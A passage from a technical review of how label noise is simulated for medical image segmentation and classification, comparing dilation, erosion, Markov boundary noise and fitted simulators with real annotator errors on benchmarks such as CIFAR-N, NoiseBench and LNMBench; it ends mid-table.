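Dilation adds a layer of pixels around the edge of a mask, and erosion removes one. They imitate annotators who habitually draw outlines too wide, perhaps to be sure of including the whole tumour, or too tight. Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa (2019), in *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation*, applied both to brain tumour outlines on MRI scans of 285 patients. In one example slice, one, three and five rounds of dilation enlarged the tumour by 15%, 39% and 61%, and as many rounds of erosion shrank it by 14%, 39% and 58%.

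The percentage change in area depends on the size and shape of the structure. Adding a one-pixel layer enlarges a round lesion by about 21% if its radius is 10 pixels, but by only 5% if its radius is 40. Five rounds of erosion erase a lesion with a radius of four pixels, so a simulator meant to imitate tight outlines can also produce missed lesions by accident.

The noise in training was milder than the example suggests. Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa set the number of rounds for each slice by drawing from a normal distribution centred on zero, dropping any minus sign and rounding down. With a variance of 5, the strongest setting they describe, this gives an average of 1.3 rounds and leaves about a third of the slices unchanged.

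Even so, the network learned the simulated bias. Its Dice score fell from 87.2 when trained on the original outlines to 85.3 with the strongest dilation and 83.6 with the strongest erosion. After training on dilated outlines, only 81.6% of the area it marked was tumour, down from 90.2%. After training on eroded outlines, it found 77.2% of the tumour area, down from 86.3%. When each slice was equally likely to be dilated or eroded, the Dice score fell only to 86.8, presumably because the opposite errors largely cancelled out, as they did with Büttner and colleagues' mixture of large and small boxes.

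Marcinkiewicz and Mrukwa recovered about 1.5 points under heavy dilation by changing the loss function to penalise false tumour pixels more. To use this remedy on real data, a researcher would first have to find out whether the annotators' outlines tend to be too large or too small.

Dilation and erosion differ from real annotation errors because they add or remove a layer of the same thickness all the way round, whereas two doctors outlining a brain tumour may agree closely where it has a sharp edge and differ by a centimetre where it fades into swollen tissue.

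### Annotators with fixed habits

For part of their study, Zhang and colleagues simulated five annotators of multiple sclerosis lesions. The first outlined lesions accurately, the second too widely and the third too tightly. The fourth drew wide outlines with small breaks, and the fifth left every mask blank. For brain tumours, they simulated the same annotators except the fifth.

Unlike a single noise setting, this reflects the fact that a dataset can contain several annotators with different habits. But the simulated habits are too regular. A radiologist completely missed an abnormality in one of the lung scans, but didn't miss every abnormality. Real misses are occasional and probably fall mostly on small or faint lesions. If an annotator never marked anything, a project manager would notice before anyone trained a model.

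A method that learns each annotator's habits also benefits when those habits are regular. When every annotator's outlines were available, Zhang and colleagues' method beat training on outlines fused by STAPLE by 12.5 points on the simulated labels for multiple sclerosis and 6.7 on those for brain tumours, compared with 4.8 on the real lung labels. This comparison between simulated and real labels is loose because the images differ and the reference outlines for the lungs were themselves fused from the radiologists' outlines.

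### Irregular boundaries

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure*, consider dilation and erosion too uniform to represent clinical annotation. They instead distorted the boundary with a Markov process, in which each random step depends only on the result of the previous one. They credit the technique to Yao and colleagues (2023). The distorted outlines look as if a hurried annotator drew them with an unsteady hand. On most of their datasets the process ran for 200 steps, and one setting determined whether the boundary tended to move inwards or outwards.

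They compared this noise with dilation and erosion on four datasets, including one for outlining the lungs on chest X-rays. The first column of figures below gives the Dice score of the corrupted training labels against the originals, and the other columns give the scores of models trained on the corrupted labels. GSD-Net is Wang and colleagues' own method.

| Noise on the lung outlines | Training labels | Cross-entropy baseline | Co-teaching | GSD-Net |
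|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, shrinking | 61.3 | 60.4 | 63.1 | 93.3 |
| Markov, growing | 74.7 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 89.3 |
| Dilation or erosion | 74.9 | 76.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 |

The last two kinds of noise damaged the labels equally by Dice score, but Co-teaching scored 76 under growing noise and 92 under dilation and erosion. This is more likely because growing noise always errs in one direction, while dilation and erosion err in opposite directions, than because irregular boundaries are harder to learn from than smooth ones. One-sided errors also did more harm in the brain tumour results. To isolate the effect of irregularity, Wang and colleagues would have had to compare growing noise with dilation alone.

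The simulated wobbles are artificial because they do not depend on what the image shows. They can move a boundary away from a clear edge, whereas human annotators tend to make mistakes where the edge is unclear. A method that looks for edges can then move the simulated boundary back. GSD-Net partly works this way, dividing the image into small patches of similar pixels and using them to refine the labels.

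SP-Guide, an older method that also relies on such patches, gives some reason for concern. When the simulated noise shrank the outlines, it came second to GSD-Net on both the lungs and a set of breast tumours. Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on real outlines of lung nodules and upper-throat tumours, drawn by four experts. They trained on one expert's outline per image and scored the models against all four experts. SP-Guide came last on both datasets, 10 and 27 points below the cross-entropy baseline. The real datasets had smaller images, which may also have made the patches too coarse.

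GSD-Net still came first on the real labels, but its lead over the baseline was only 1.3 points for the nodules and 2.4 for the throat tumours, compared with 7 to 33 points on the simulated noise. The lead may have been smaller partly because the experts disagreed less than the simulated labels differed from the originals. The simulated tests also favoured GSD-Net because Wang and colleagues set the share of pixels to treat as unreliable according to the actual noise rate, which would be unknown for real labels.

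Other simulators let the experimenter choose particular faults. Guan, Samala and Chen (2022), in *Informing selection of performance metrics for medical image segmentation evaluation*, describe a tool from the US Food and Drug Administration that can resize, shift or rotate an outline and add spikes to it. It can also split the outline into waves, then keep the broad curves, randomly alter the medium-sized ones and remove the finest, which changes the contour without losing the overall shape. Guan and colleagues used the tool to create ten simulated annotators and applied them to tumour outlines from 230 patients.

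Guan and colleagues wanted to compare scoring methods rather than train models, and they found that the worst annotator depended on the method used. The annotator who added outward spikes came in the middle by Dice score but joint last by Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between two outlines. In a benchmark that reports only Dice scores, a mistake that matters to a surgeon may therefore barely affect the result. However, Guan and colleagues set the size of each fault by hand and placed the spikes at random angles, whereas a human annotator is more likely to add a spike where a blood vessel touches the tumour.

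### Fitting a simulator to recorded disagreement

If several people have annotated some of the cases, an experimenter can measure how their annotations differ and generate errors with the same statistics. *Framing image registration as a landmark detection problem for label-noise-aware task representation* (Waldmannstetter, Ezhov and colleagues, 2023) does this for landmarks. Image registration lines up two scans, here brain scans from before and after tumour surgery. Experts had marked 739 matching points for the software to align, and a sample of 399 had a second annotation. Most pairs of marks were within about 5 mm of each other, and a few were up to 24 mm apart.

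Waldmannstetter and colleagues used these differences to create 20 virtual annotators. They moved each landmark along all three axes, drawing each offset from the recorded differences and multiplying it by an annotator-specific factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They then rescored the 15 algorithms submitted to a registration competition using HitR, the share of landmarks an algorithm places within a tolerated distance. The algorithms' scores varied between annotators and overlapped, which supports the organisers' decision to award prizes by tier instead of exact rank. Because the noise was added to the test labels, the study tested how far a ranking could be trusted.

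Sampling from real differences gives the offsets a realistic range, including the occasional very large one. But the factor for each annotator only changes the size of that person's errors, so it can't represent someone who always marks a point too far to the left. The simulated offsets are also no larger near the tumour, where Waldmannstetter and colleagues suspect that real annotators are less consistent. The published plot shows total distances between marks. If the researchers drew from those distances separately for each axis, the simulated offsets would typically be about 1.7 times too long.

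Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst built a more elaborate generator for boxes. They needed it to test KαLOS, their measure of agreement, because nobody knows the true level of agreement in a real dataset. Most earlier box simulators assumed that errors are equally likely in every direction and that annotators miss large and small objects equally often. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst checked such assumptions against three collections with several annotators per image: everyday photographs, historical documents and the VinDr-CXR chest X-rays. They found that:

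- Very large shifts in position were more common than a bell curve predicts.
- Boxes tended to shift horizontally or vertically, perhaps because annotators often disagree about only one side.
- Small objects had larger errors in relation to their size, and annotators were more likely to disagree about whether they existed.
- Annotators were more likely to split a large object into two boxes, or to merge two into one.

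The generator reproduces these patterns in a fixed order. It first removes and adds boxes, then splits and merges some, changes the class of others, and finally shifts and resizes the remaining boxes. A single setting controls the overall amount of noise.

Fitting corrects the size and frequency of errors if the data resemble the intended use. Each additional box raised the expected number of unmatched boxes by about 29% in the chest X-rays and by 2% in the everyday photographs. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst averaged the three collections in their experiments, so a medical benchmark should refit the generator to medical images. Even then, the count of missed findings may be too high, because two boxes matched only if they overlapped by at least half of their combined area, and radiologists can draw very different boxes around the same diffuse shadow.

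The evidence for how the generator chooses the wrong class is weaker. It swaps classes that look similar as measured by CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. In the everyday photographs, the correlation between this similarity and the annotators' actual confusions was statistically significant, but its magnitude was only 0.135, so similarity accounts for about 2% of the variation in confusion. Chest X-ray findings with high CLIP similarity may not be the ones that radiologists confuse.

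Using disagreement between annotators as a substitute for error causes some problems. If two annotators make independent errors of the same typical size, their annotations typically differ by about 1.4 times that size. Adding such differences to a correct label therefore exaggerates the noise, and it leaves out any mistakes the annotators share. Disagreement also doesn't show who is right when only one annotator has marked a finding. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst therefore remove and add boxes with equal probability, although radiologists may well overlook more findings than they invent.

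Both fitted simulators also largely ignore the image. A detection model suggests plausible places for Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst's false boxes, but blur or an overlapping rib has no effect on the other errors. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst acknowledge this and say their generator would need information about visual uncertainty before wider use in training models. They tested how well each statistical model fitted the recorded differences but did not compare the finished synthetic annotations directly with real ones.

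| Simulator | Human error it imitates | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pixel or voxel flips | Stray clicks, at best | Speckles far from any boundary |
| Dilation and erosion | Drawing too wide or too tight | A layer of even thickness |
| Zhang and colleagues' annotators | Personal habits and missed lesions | The same habit on every image |
| Markov boundaries | A hurried or unsteady outline | Wobbles even along clear edges |
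| Guan and colleagues' annotators | Chosen faults, such as shifts and spikes | Sizes set by hand and random positions |
| Waldmannstetter and colleagues' landmarks | Differences in placing a point | The same spread near and far from a tumour |
| Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst's boxes | Differences in position, size, class and existence | Most errors unrelated to image quality |

### A segmentation benchmark with real errors

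Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, used outlines that annotators or software had produced, rather than simulating errors. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient data. Each hospital trains the model on its own images and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which combines them. Nobody can inspect all the labels in one place, so a hospital with poor annotations may go unnoticed. Bujotzek and colleagues imitated this arrangement by dividing each of six datasets among three to five simulated hospitals, for example by scanner make.

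For the noisy labels in five of the datasets, the researchers picked one annotator's outline at random for each image. They combined the annotators' outlines by majority vote or STAPLE to make the clean labels. The sixth dataset, MMIA, had outlines from software and better ones from experts. The researchers judged how clean each consensus outline was by how well the annotators agreed with one another and with it.

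| Dataset | Images | Real errors | Clean labels | Quality of consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGA | Retinal photographs | Boundaries | Majority vote | High |
| MouseT | CT scans of mouse tumours | Mostly boundaries, some missed or extra structures | STAPLE | High |
| LIDC | CT scans of the chest | Mostly boundaries, some missed or extra structures | Majority vote | Intermediate |
| MMIS | MRI scans of throat tumours | Mostly boundaries, some missed or extra structures | Majority vote | Intermediate |
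| GleasonHD | Prostate tissue | Boundaries, missed or extra structures, confused classes | STAPLE | Low |
| MMIA | MRI scans of breast tumours | Mostly missed or extra structures | Expert | Not applicable |

The standard method, FedAvg, averages the hospitals' models and has no protection against label noise. Bujotzek and colleagues compared it with four specialised methods. FedSelect favours the training cases and hospitals that seem most useful, IOP-FL adapts the shared model to each hospital, and FedCorr replaces labels it judges to be wrong. FedA3I gives hospitals different weights according to whether they tend to outline too much or too little. These are the Dice scores against the clean labels:

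| Dataset | FedAvg, clean training labels | FedAvg, noisy | FedSelect, noisy | IOP-FL, noisy | FedCorr, noisy | FedA3I, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIGA | 93.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| MouseT | 92.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| LIDC | 56.4 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| MMIS | 81.2 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| GleasonHD | 32.1 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 35.0 | 30.4 |
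| MMIA | 68.3 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 63.8 |

Noisy labels lowered FedAvg's performance by between 1.5 and 7.1 points. The drop was smallest on GleasonHD, but this doesn't show robustness, because the model did badly there even with clean labels, and the annotators disagreed so much that the clean labels were doubtful too.

Few of the specialised methods reliably beat FedAvg. FedSelect ranked first overall, but with noisy labels its lead over FedAvg was less than one point on four of the six datasets. FedA3I did worse than FedAvg on five. IOP-FL accounted for most of the gains in Dice score that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For each method, Bujotzek and colleagues chose the settings with the best average performance across the datasets, so some methods might do better if tuned for each dataset.

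A higher score with noisy labels also doesn't prove that a method resists noise, because the method may train better models even when the labels are clean. On MMIA, IOP-FL led FedAvg by 1.5 points with clean labels and by 6.2 with noisy ones, so it seems to have handled the software's errors better. On GleasonHD, FedCorr's lead shrank from 7.0 points with clean labels to 4.4 with noisy ones. Either FedCorr suits that dataset for other reasons, or the supposedly clean labels contained enough errors for it to correct.

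The distribution of errors among hospitals also mattered. On LIDC, FedAvg scored 56.7 when half of every hospital's labels were noisy, with no loss from the noise. It scored 52.6 when two of the four hospitals had only noisy labels, even though only 29% of all labels were noisy in that case. Mixed labels within a hospital may let some errors cancel out during training, while a hospital with only noisy labels pulls the shared model towards its errors.

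The benchmark uses real noise but is not realistic in every respect. Where the clean label is a majority vote, each pixel gets the label that a randomly chosen annotator is most likely to give it, ties aside. Those datasets therefore test only how well a method copes with individual annotators' deviations from the majority. Only MMIS assigns images to hospitals by annotator, so the other datasets do not test what happens when each hospital has its own drawing habits.

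Bujotzek and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested federated methods mostly on synthetic noise, but their own benchmark has no synthetic arm, so it cannot show whether rankings from synthetic tests carry over to real labels. To test that, they would have to corrupt the clean outlines of the same images, match the real noise in amount and in its distribution among the hospitals, and retrain all five methods.

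## Testing simulated noise against human labels

The most direct way to find out whether simulated noise behaves like human noise is to put both on the same images. In a matched control, the synthetic labels also have the same transition matrix as the human ones. The experimenter needs a reference label and a human label for every training image, and then:

1. Measures the transition matrix of the human labels.
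2. Uses it to draw a synthetic label for each image.
3. Trains the same model on the human labels and on the synthetic labels, several times each.
4. Scores both versions on the same clean test labels and compares them.

The first two steps are close to shuffling the human labels among the images of each true class. If annotators graded 100 eyes with mild retinopathy and recorded 54 as healthy, 30 as mild and 16 as something worse, the synthetic labels contain about the same number of each grade, assigned to those eyes at random. This preserves the noise rate, the differences between classes and the direction of confusion, and removes only the link between a label and its image. If the model does worse on the human labels, the reason must be which images the annotators got wrong.

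### CIFAR-N

The best-known matched control uses everyday photographs. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) collected human labels for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels wide and fall into ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. They recruited 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and three workers labelled each image. Workers earned three cents for each task of ten images and had two minutes to finish it. Those who completed many tasks shared a bonus. The researchers blocked workers who answered in a fixed pattern, but did not use the correct labels to reject poor work.

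They made several training sets from these labels. Taking the majority label gave a noise rate of 9%. Taking one worker's label per image gave three sets with rates of about 18%. For the "worst" set, they used a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers had given one, which brought the rate to 40%. They also collected one label per image for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 40% of those were wrong. Some of these "errors" are debatable. For photographs of a man holding a flatfish, workers tended to choose "man", but the reference label was "flatfish".

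Wei and colleagues tested whether human labeling errors depend only on an image's class, in which case workers would mistake every kind of deer for a horse equally often. They trained a network on the correct labels and used its internal representations of the images to divide each class into five clusters of similar images. The mix of human labels differed visibly between clusters of the same class, while the mix of matched synthetic labels was nearly the same across clusters.

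A formal test compared the distance between each cluster's human and synthetic labels with the distance between synthetic labels under two different clusterings. The test was repeated ten times with randomly altered versions of the images. It rejected class-only noise with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶, meaning that class-only noise would almost never produce a difference this large.

Even a small effect can produce such a tiny p-value, because p-values also shrink as data grows. Suppose workers mislabel 17% of the images in one cluster and 19% in another. With 250 images in each cluster, the p-value is about 0.56. With 25,000 in each, it is about 6 in a billion, although the two-percentage-point difference would hardly affect training. The ten repeats also exaggerate the evidence, because they reuse the same images and human labels while the test treats every distance as independent. If the repeats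 added no information, the p-value would be nearer 0.0001.

That is still strong evidence against class-only noise for the dataset as a whole, but not for every class. The p-value for automobiles was 0.13, and the results for about half of the CIFAR-100 classes were not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so a real difference would be harder to detect.

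### The effect on accuracy

Accuracy is a better guide to the size of the effect. The table shows accuracy after training on synthetic labels minus accuracy after training on human labels, in percentage points. Forward correction adjusts the loss using an estimated transition matrix, and Co-teaching+ is a later version of Co-teaching.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 9% noise | CIFAR-10, about 18% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
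|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy baseline | 4.4 | 4.5 to 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Forward correction | 4.3 | 4.3 to 4.9 | 7.1 | −0.1 |
| Co-teaching+ | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| DivideMix | 0.0 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ELR | −0.8 | −1.0 to −0.5 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

For ordinary training, the gap between the effects of human and synthetic noise is largest at 40% noise, but simulation understates the harm most, proportionally, at 9%. At 9%, the baseline scored 92.9% with clean labels, 92.1% with synthetic noise and 87.8% with human noise. Human errors therefore lowered the score by about 5 points, more than six times the 0.8-point drop from synthetic errors. At 40%, the drops were 15.2 points with human errors and 6.2 with synthetic ones. A carefully labelled clinical dataset is more likely to have a noise rate near 9% than 40%.

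The type of noise also changed which method looked best. On the 40% set with synthetic labels, the original Co-teaching scored 85.7%, one point below the baseline. With human labels, it scored 83.8% and beat the baseline by six points. ELR went from nearly five points behind the baseline to almost six ahead. A researcher who tested only with the synthetic labels would have rejected two methods that helped a lot on the human ones. Gu and colleagues' simulated annotators shifted Co-teaching's results in the opposite direction, making its lead over the baseline much smaller than it was under random flips. Making noise depend on the image therefore doesn't guarantee that a method's results will shift in the same direction as with human labels.

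The gap on CIFAR-100 is small compared with the roughly 20 points that the baseline lost with either kind of noisy label. One possible reason is that a matrix for 100 narrow classes captures much of what a matrix for ten broad classes leaves out. "Deer" covers many kinds of picture, some much easier to mistake for a horse than others, while the images within a narrow class have more in common. If so, the gap could be large in medicine, where a task often has two to five classes and "mild" covers both obvious and barely visible disease.

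### Memorised errors and learned errors

Wei and colleagues found that a network memorised wrong human labels more readily than wrong synthetic ones. They counted an image as memorised when the network gave one class a probability above 95%.

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, looked more closely at one of the sets with about 18% noise. They trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of the labels under study, and compared how often the networks predicted a label when it was in the training data and when it was not. Suppose a deer is mislabelled "horse". If networks trained on this label call the deer a horse 90% of the time, and the others do so 5% of the time, the networks have memorised the error. If the figures are 90% and 80%, they have mostly learned it from other deer mislabelled the same way.

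Lim and colleagues found that networks learned more of the human labelling errors than of matched synthetic ones. Many of the images whose wrong labels were learned formed tight groups, such as a set of similar deer that workers had labelled as horses. Networks often failed to learn the synthetic errors. Much of what the 95% threshold counts as memorisation may therefore be ordinary learning from consistent mistakes. This is a problem for noisy-label methods that identify wrong labels by how hard they are to fit.

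Lim and colleagues used this finding to build a generator that mislabels every image in chosen groups of similar images. At 35% noise on CIFAR-10, the methods they tested scored 4.5 to 9 points lower than when errors were placed along the boundaries between classes. The generator is a useful stress test, but human annotators usually label some of the images in such a group correctly. Comparing two generators also can't show which is closer to human noise.

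### A matched control on text

In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) compared real label noise with matched synthetic noise. Their models marked the names of people, organisations and places in news articles. They had six sets of real labels for the same 5,885 sentences, from experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and a language model. For each set, they made synthetic labels by applying that set's transition matrix word by word. They scored the models by F1, which penalises both missed and false names and has a maximum of 100.

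On average, F1 was 76.9 with synthetic noise and 74.4 with real noise. As with CIFAR-10, the simulation underestimated the harm most, proportionally, at the lowest noise rate, where the experts' errors reduced F1 from 94.0 to 89.8 and their synthetic equivalents reduced it only to 93.7. The matching was imperfect because several wrong words can belong to one name. For most of the sets, this gave the synthetic labels noticeably more wrong names than the real ones, so the matching probably doesn't explain the extra harm from real noise.

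The gap was 6.0 points for the language model's labels but −2.8 points for labels that combined hand-written rules with other automatic sources. A matched control on doctors' labels therefore might not predict what happens with labels from report-reading software.

### Why web noise looks milder

*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that real noise harms networks much less than synthetic noise does. The researchers searched the web for the class names in Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Workers checked 212,588 of the resulting images. The researchers then replaced up to 80% of the clean training images with web images that the workers had judged to be wrongly labelled.

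For comparison, they applied symmetric noise at the same rates. On Stanford Cars, a network trained from scratch reached an average peak accuracy of 77.7% with web noise and 53.8% with symmetric noise. Jiang and Yang (2020), in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, report a larger gap from the same collection, with accuracy at 60% noise of 66% for web noise and 9% for synthetic noise. On Mini-ImageNet, the difference in peak accuracy disappeared when the network had first been trained on ImageNet. This is unsurprising because Mini-ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so the network had already seen correctly labeled examples of them.

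The two experiments differ in almost every part of the comparison:

| | Wei and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of errors | People labelling images | Web search results |
| What the experimenter changes | The label | The image |
| True class of a mislabelled image | Always on the class list | Sometimes not on the list |
| Synthetic noise | Same transition matrix | Symmetric, at the same rate |
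| Noise with the worse results for ordinary training | Human | Synthetic |

The choice of synthetic noise probably explains much of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues show that web noise is milder than symmetric noise, and Wei and colleagues show that human noise on CIFAR-10 is harsher than class-based noise with the same matrix. Both findings can be true because they compare real noise with different kinds of synthetic noise. With 196 car models, a symmetric flip usually labels a car as a very different model, while a web search tends to return a similar one. Gu and colleagues also found random flips much more harmful than plausible errors when there were 100 classes.

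Images from outside the class list may also do less damage. A web search for "ladybug" can return a fly. If the collection has no class for flies, its test set has no flies either, so a network that learns to classify flies as ladybugs may lose little accuracy. A deer labeled "horse" does more harm because the test set contains deer. An ordinary transition matrix has no row for the fly, so a matched control for web noise would need extra classes for such images.

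Other comparisons with symmetric noise fit this explanation. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) reports that text models generalise much better under real noise than under symmetric noise at the same rate. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) argues that real errors lie near class boundaries and so do less damage than synthetic ones, which leaves less room for noisy-label methods to improve results. This could explain why Jiang and colleagues' own method gained 16.3 points on Mini-ImageNet at 50% symmetric noise but only 2.4 at 50% web noise. The argument does not hold for CIFAR-10, where human errors did more damage than matched synthetic ones.

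Some findings are similar under synthetic and human label noise. *LARP* (2025) studies how much performance is lost when several learning methods have to use the same filtered dataset. It reports similar results with uniform synthetic noise and with one set of human labels from CIFAR-10N, the ten-class part of CIFAR-N. Whether simple noise is good enough depends on what the experimenter wants to measure.

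### "Real" noise at a chosen rate

Experimenters don't control how often annotators make errors, so they have to intervene to get a particular noise rate. In CIFAR-N, each worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and the "worst" set reaches 40% by deliberately choosing a wrong label whenever at least one of three workers gave one. If three in four people label an image correctly, the chance that at least one of three workers gets it wrong is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, so in this set the image is more likely to have a wrong label than a correct one. The largest accuracy gap, nine points, therefore comes from labels that no ordinary labelling procedure would produce, which makes the sets with 9% and 18% noise better evidence.

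Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, used a gentler method on photographs with about 51 human labels each. They flattened each image's distribution of labels, then drew a label from it. In their example setting, an image labelled "cat" by 80% of people and "dog" by 20% becomes 67% "cat" and 33% "dog". An image that everyone labelled the same way keeps its label, so the errors remain on the images that people found difficult.

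Some of the label noise in their medical dataset, NoisyCXR, is simulated. The dataset contains 26,684 chest X-rays with labels for signs of pneumonia, based on a comparison between software-extracted labels and radiologists' later readings. The software had labelled 12,539 of the images with "consolidation" or "infiltration" but not "pneumonia", and it was unclear whether these should count as positive. Bernhardt and colleagues gave 90% of them the radiologists' label and flipped that label for the other 10%, chosen at random. About 1,254 of the dataset's 3,352 wrong labels, or 37%, are therefore random flips. A method that does well on NoisyCXR may do so partly because it handles random noise well.

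### Checks for a clinical dataset

A clinical team with several annotators per case can compare human and simulated errors before training any model. The reference label should come from a better source than the same annotators' majority vote, which would hide the mistakes they share.

**Confusion by grade.** The team builds a transition matrix for each annotator and compares it with the simulator's. This can rule out symmetric or next-class noise, but noise matched to the annotators' matrices passes automatically. The test is also weak for classes with few cases. For example, none of Krause and colleagues' 50 severe cases received the grade "none", but that would happen about 8% of the time even under symmetric noise at 20%.

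**Error by difficulty.** The team compares error rates on easy and difficult cases within each true class. Bernhardt and colleagues measure difficulty by how widely an image's labels spread across the classes. This works with 51 labels per image, but with only three, a single random slip makes an easy case look difficult. A safer method is to judge difficulty from two annotators and measure the errors of the third. For example, among cases whose true class is "moderate", the third annotator might mislabel 8% of those on which the other two agree and 30% of those on which they differ. If there are enough cases to rule out chance, the errors do not depend on class alone. The team can also measure difficulty by image sharpness or lesion size.

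*Automated detection of poor-quality data* describes a related check for chest X-rays. Software picks out images whose labels look wrong, and radiologists read these along with images whose labels look right. If the suspected errors fall on difficult images, the radiologists should agree less on those images than on the others. The design tests whether agreement on the suspect images is no better than chance. This is hard to establish because a small sample can fail to detect moderate agreement. Comparing agreement between the two groups directly would be more informative.

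If two annotators each mislabel 10% of cases independently, both should be wrong in 1%. If a team finds that both are wrong in 6%, it can reject independence even with only 100 cases, because independent annotators would make six or more joint errors in about one of every 2,000 samples of that size.

The team cannot yet reject noise that depends only on the true class. Suppose one-sixth of the cases have mild disease, and each annotator independently mislabels 60% of those and makes no other errors. Each annotator is then wrong in 10% of all cases. Both are wrong in 6%, compared with the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all cases, even though their errors are independent within every class. The team therefore has to repeat the check within each class. Any excess that remains must come from something other than the class, such as difficult images or instructions that misled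 both annotators.

The published CIFAR-10N figures allow a rough version of this check. If the three workers had erred independently, about 44% of the images would have at least one wrong label, but only 40% did, so the errors overlapped more often than chance predicts. In one of the sets with 18% noise, 74% of the cat labels were correct. If the other two sets were about as accurate, independence predicts that all three workers would be right for 41% of cats, but they were right for 49%. For automobiles, independence predicts 61% and the actual figure was 59%. This fits the clustering test, which found clear evidence against class-only noise in every class except automobiles.

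Workers also made the same mistake on the same image more often than the transition matrix predicts. All three agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all correct on 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for about 240 images. Independent draws from the matrix would produce about 30 such images. For some of the 240, the reference label may be wrong rather than the workers' label.

Failing these checks affects methods as well as benchmarks. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (2019), motivated by medical imaging, learns a transition matrix for each annotator and acknowledges that assuming errors don't depend on the image is a limitation. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) adds a matrix that all simulated annotators share. Methods that assumed errors were only individual performed worse when many mistakes came from the shared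 matrix. The simulator still draws each annotator's label separately, so it imitates a common tendency to confuse two classes better than it imitates annotators making the same mistake together on one case.

### The missing medical experiment

No published medical study appears to have run a full matched control. Gao and colleagues came closest with their colonoscopy videos, but they matched the simulated noise only to the human noise rate, not to the transition matrix. Their comparison of label distributions therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing the right images to mislabel from that of choosing realistic wrong classes. Their accuracies on simulated and human labels aren't comparable either, because the two came from different collections.

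The video test set was too small for such a comparison. Each of the 15 videos accounted for 6.7 percentage points of accuracy, more than the gap for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at 9% or 18% noise. The paper's method classified 13 of the 15 correctly after training on the beginners' labels, the same number as a model trained on the correct labels.

Ma and colleagues tested methods on simulated and real medical noise, but used different datasets for each. Simulating the errors in the outline datasets that Bujotzek and colleagues assembled would require more than a transition matrix, because errors in neighbouring pixels occur together. The retinal photographs in DRTiD would be easier to use. An experimenter could shuffle the health workers' grades among photographs with the same expert grade, train one model on the original grades and another on the shuffled grades, and compare their results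 on photographs set aside for testing.

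## Whether benchmark results hold on real clinical noise

A hospital team choosing a training method for imperfectly labeled data wants to know whether the method that performs best on simulated noise would also perform best on the team's own data. LNMBench gives the most direct evidence, because Ma and colleagues ran the same methods on both simulated and real noise.

### Ten methods and seven datasets

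LNMBench compares ten noisy-label methods with a cross-entropy baseline. The methods fall into four families:

- T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate a transition matrix from the noisy data and correct the training for it. They assume that errors depend only on the true class.
- SCE and CDR don't try to find the wrong labels. SCE adds a term to the loss so that labels the network strongly disagrees with count for relatively less. CDR holds back the parameters that seem to matter only for fitting wrong labels, on the assumption that a network learns correct labels first.
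- Co-teaching, Co-teaching+, CoDis and JoCoR train two networks together and learn mainly from the cases with the lowest loss, meaning those the networks fit best. They assume that wrong labels are harder to fit, and they need the noise rate to decide how many cases to leave out.
- DivideMix and DISC also look for labels that the network fits badly, but they keep the images and use the network's own predictions as replacement labels. This works only if those predictions are better than the labels they replace.

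Four of the datasets have noise injected at rates of 20%, 50% and 90%, though a test at 90% has little bearing on clinical data. PathMNIST has 89,996 training images of tissue in nine classes of similar size. The classes vary more in size in DermaMNIST (skin lesions), BloodMNIST (blood cells) and OrganCMNIST (organs on CT scans). The other three have real annotation noise. DRTiD and Kaggle DR+ contain retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays labelled by software.

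Networks often learn the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later, so test accuracy depends on when training stops. Ma and colleagues therefore report three accuracies for each method, averaged over three runs. The best-epoch score is the highest test accuracy during training, but in practice nobody could identify that epoch without the test labels. The validation score is the test accuracy at the epoch that does best on a separate set of noisy labels, and a hospital could choose an epoch this way. The last-epoch score is the average test accuracy over the final five epochs.

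### Winning on PathMNIST and losing on DRTiD

These are the last-epoch accuracies. The PathMNIST column is for 50% instance-dependent noise, and the other columns are for real noise.

| Method | PathMNIST | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy baseline | 56.5 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| T-Revision | 53.1 | 40.2 | 57.8 | 33.6 |
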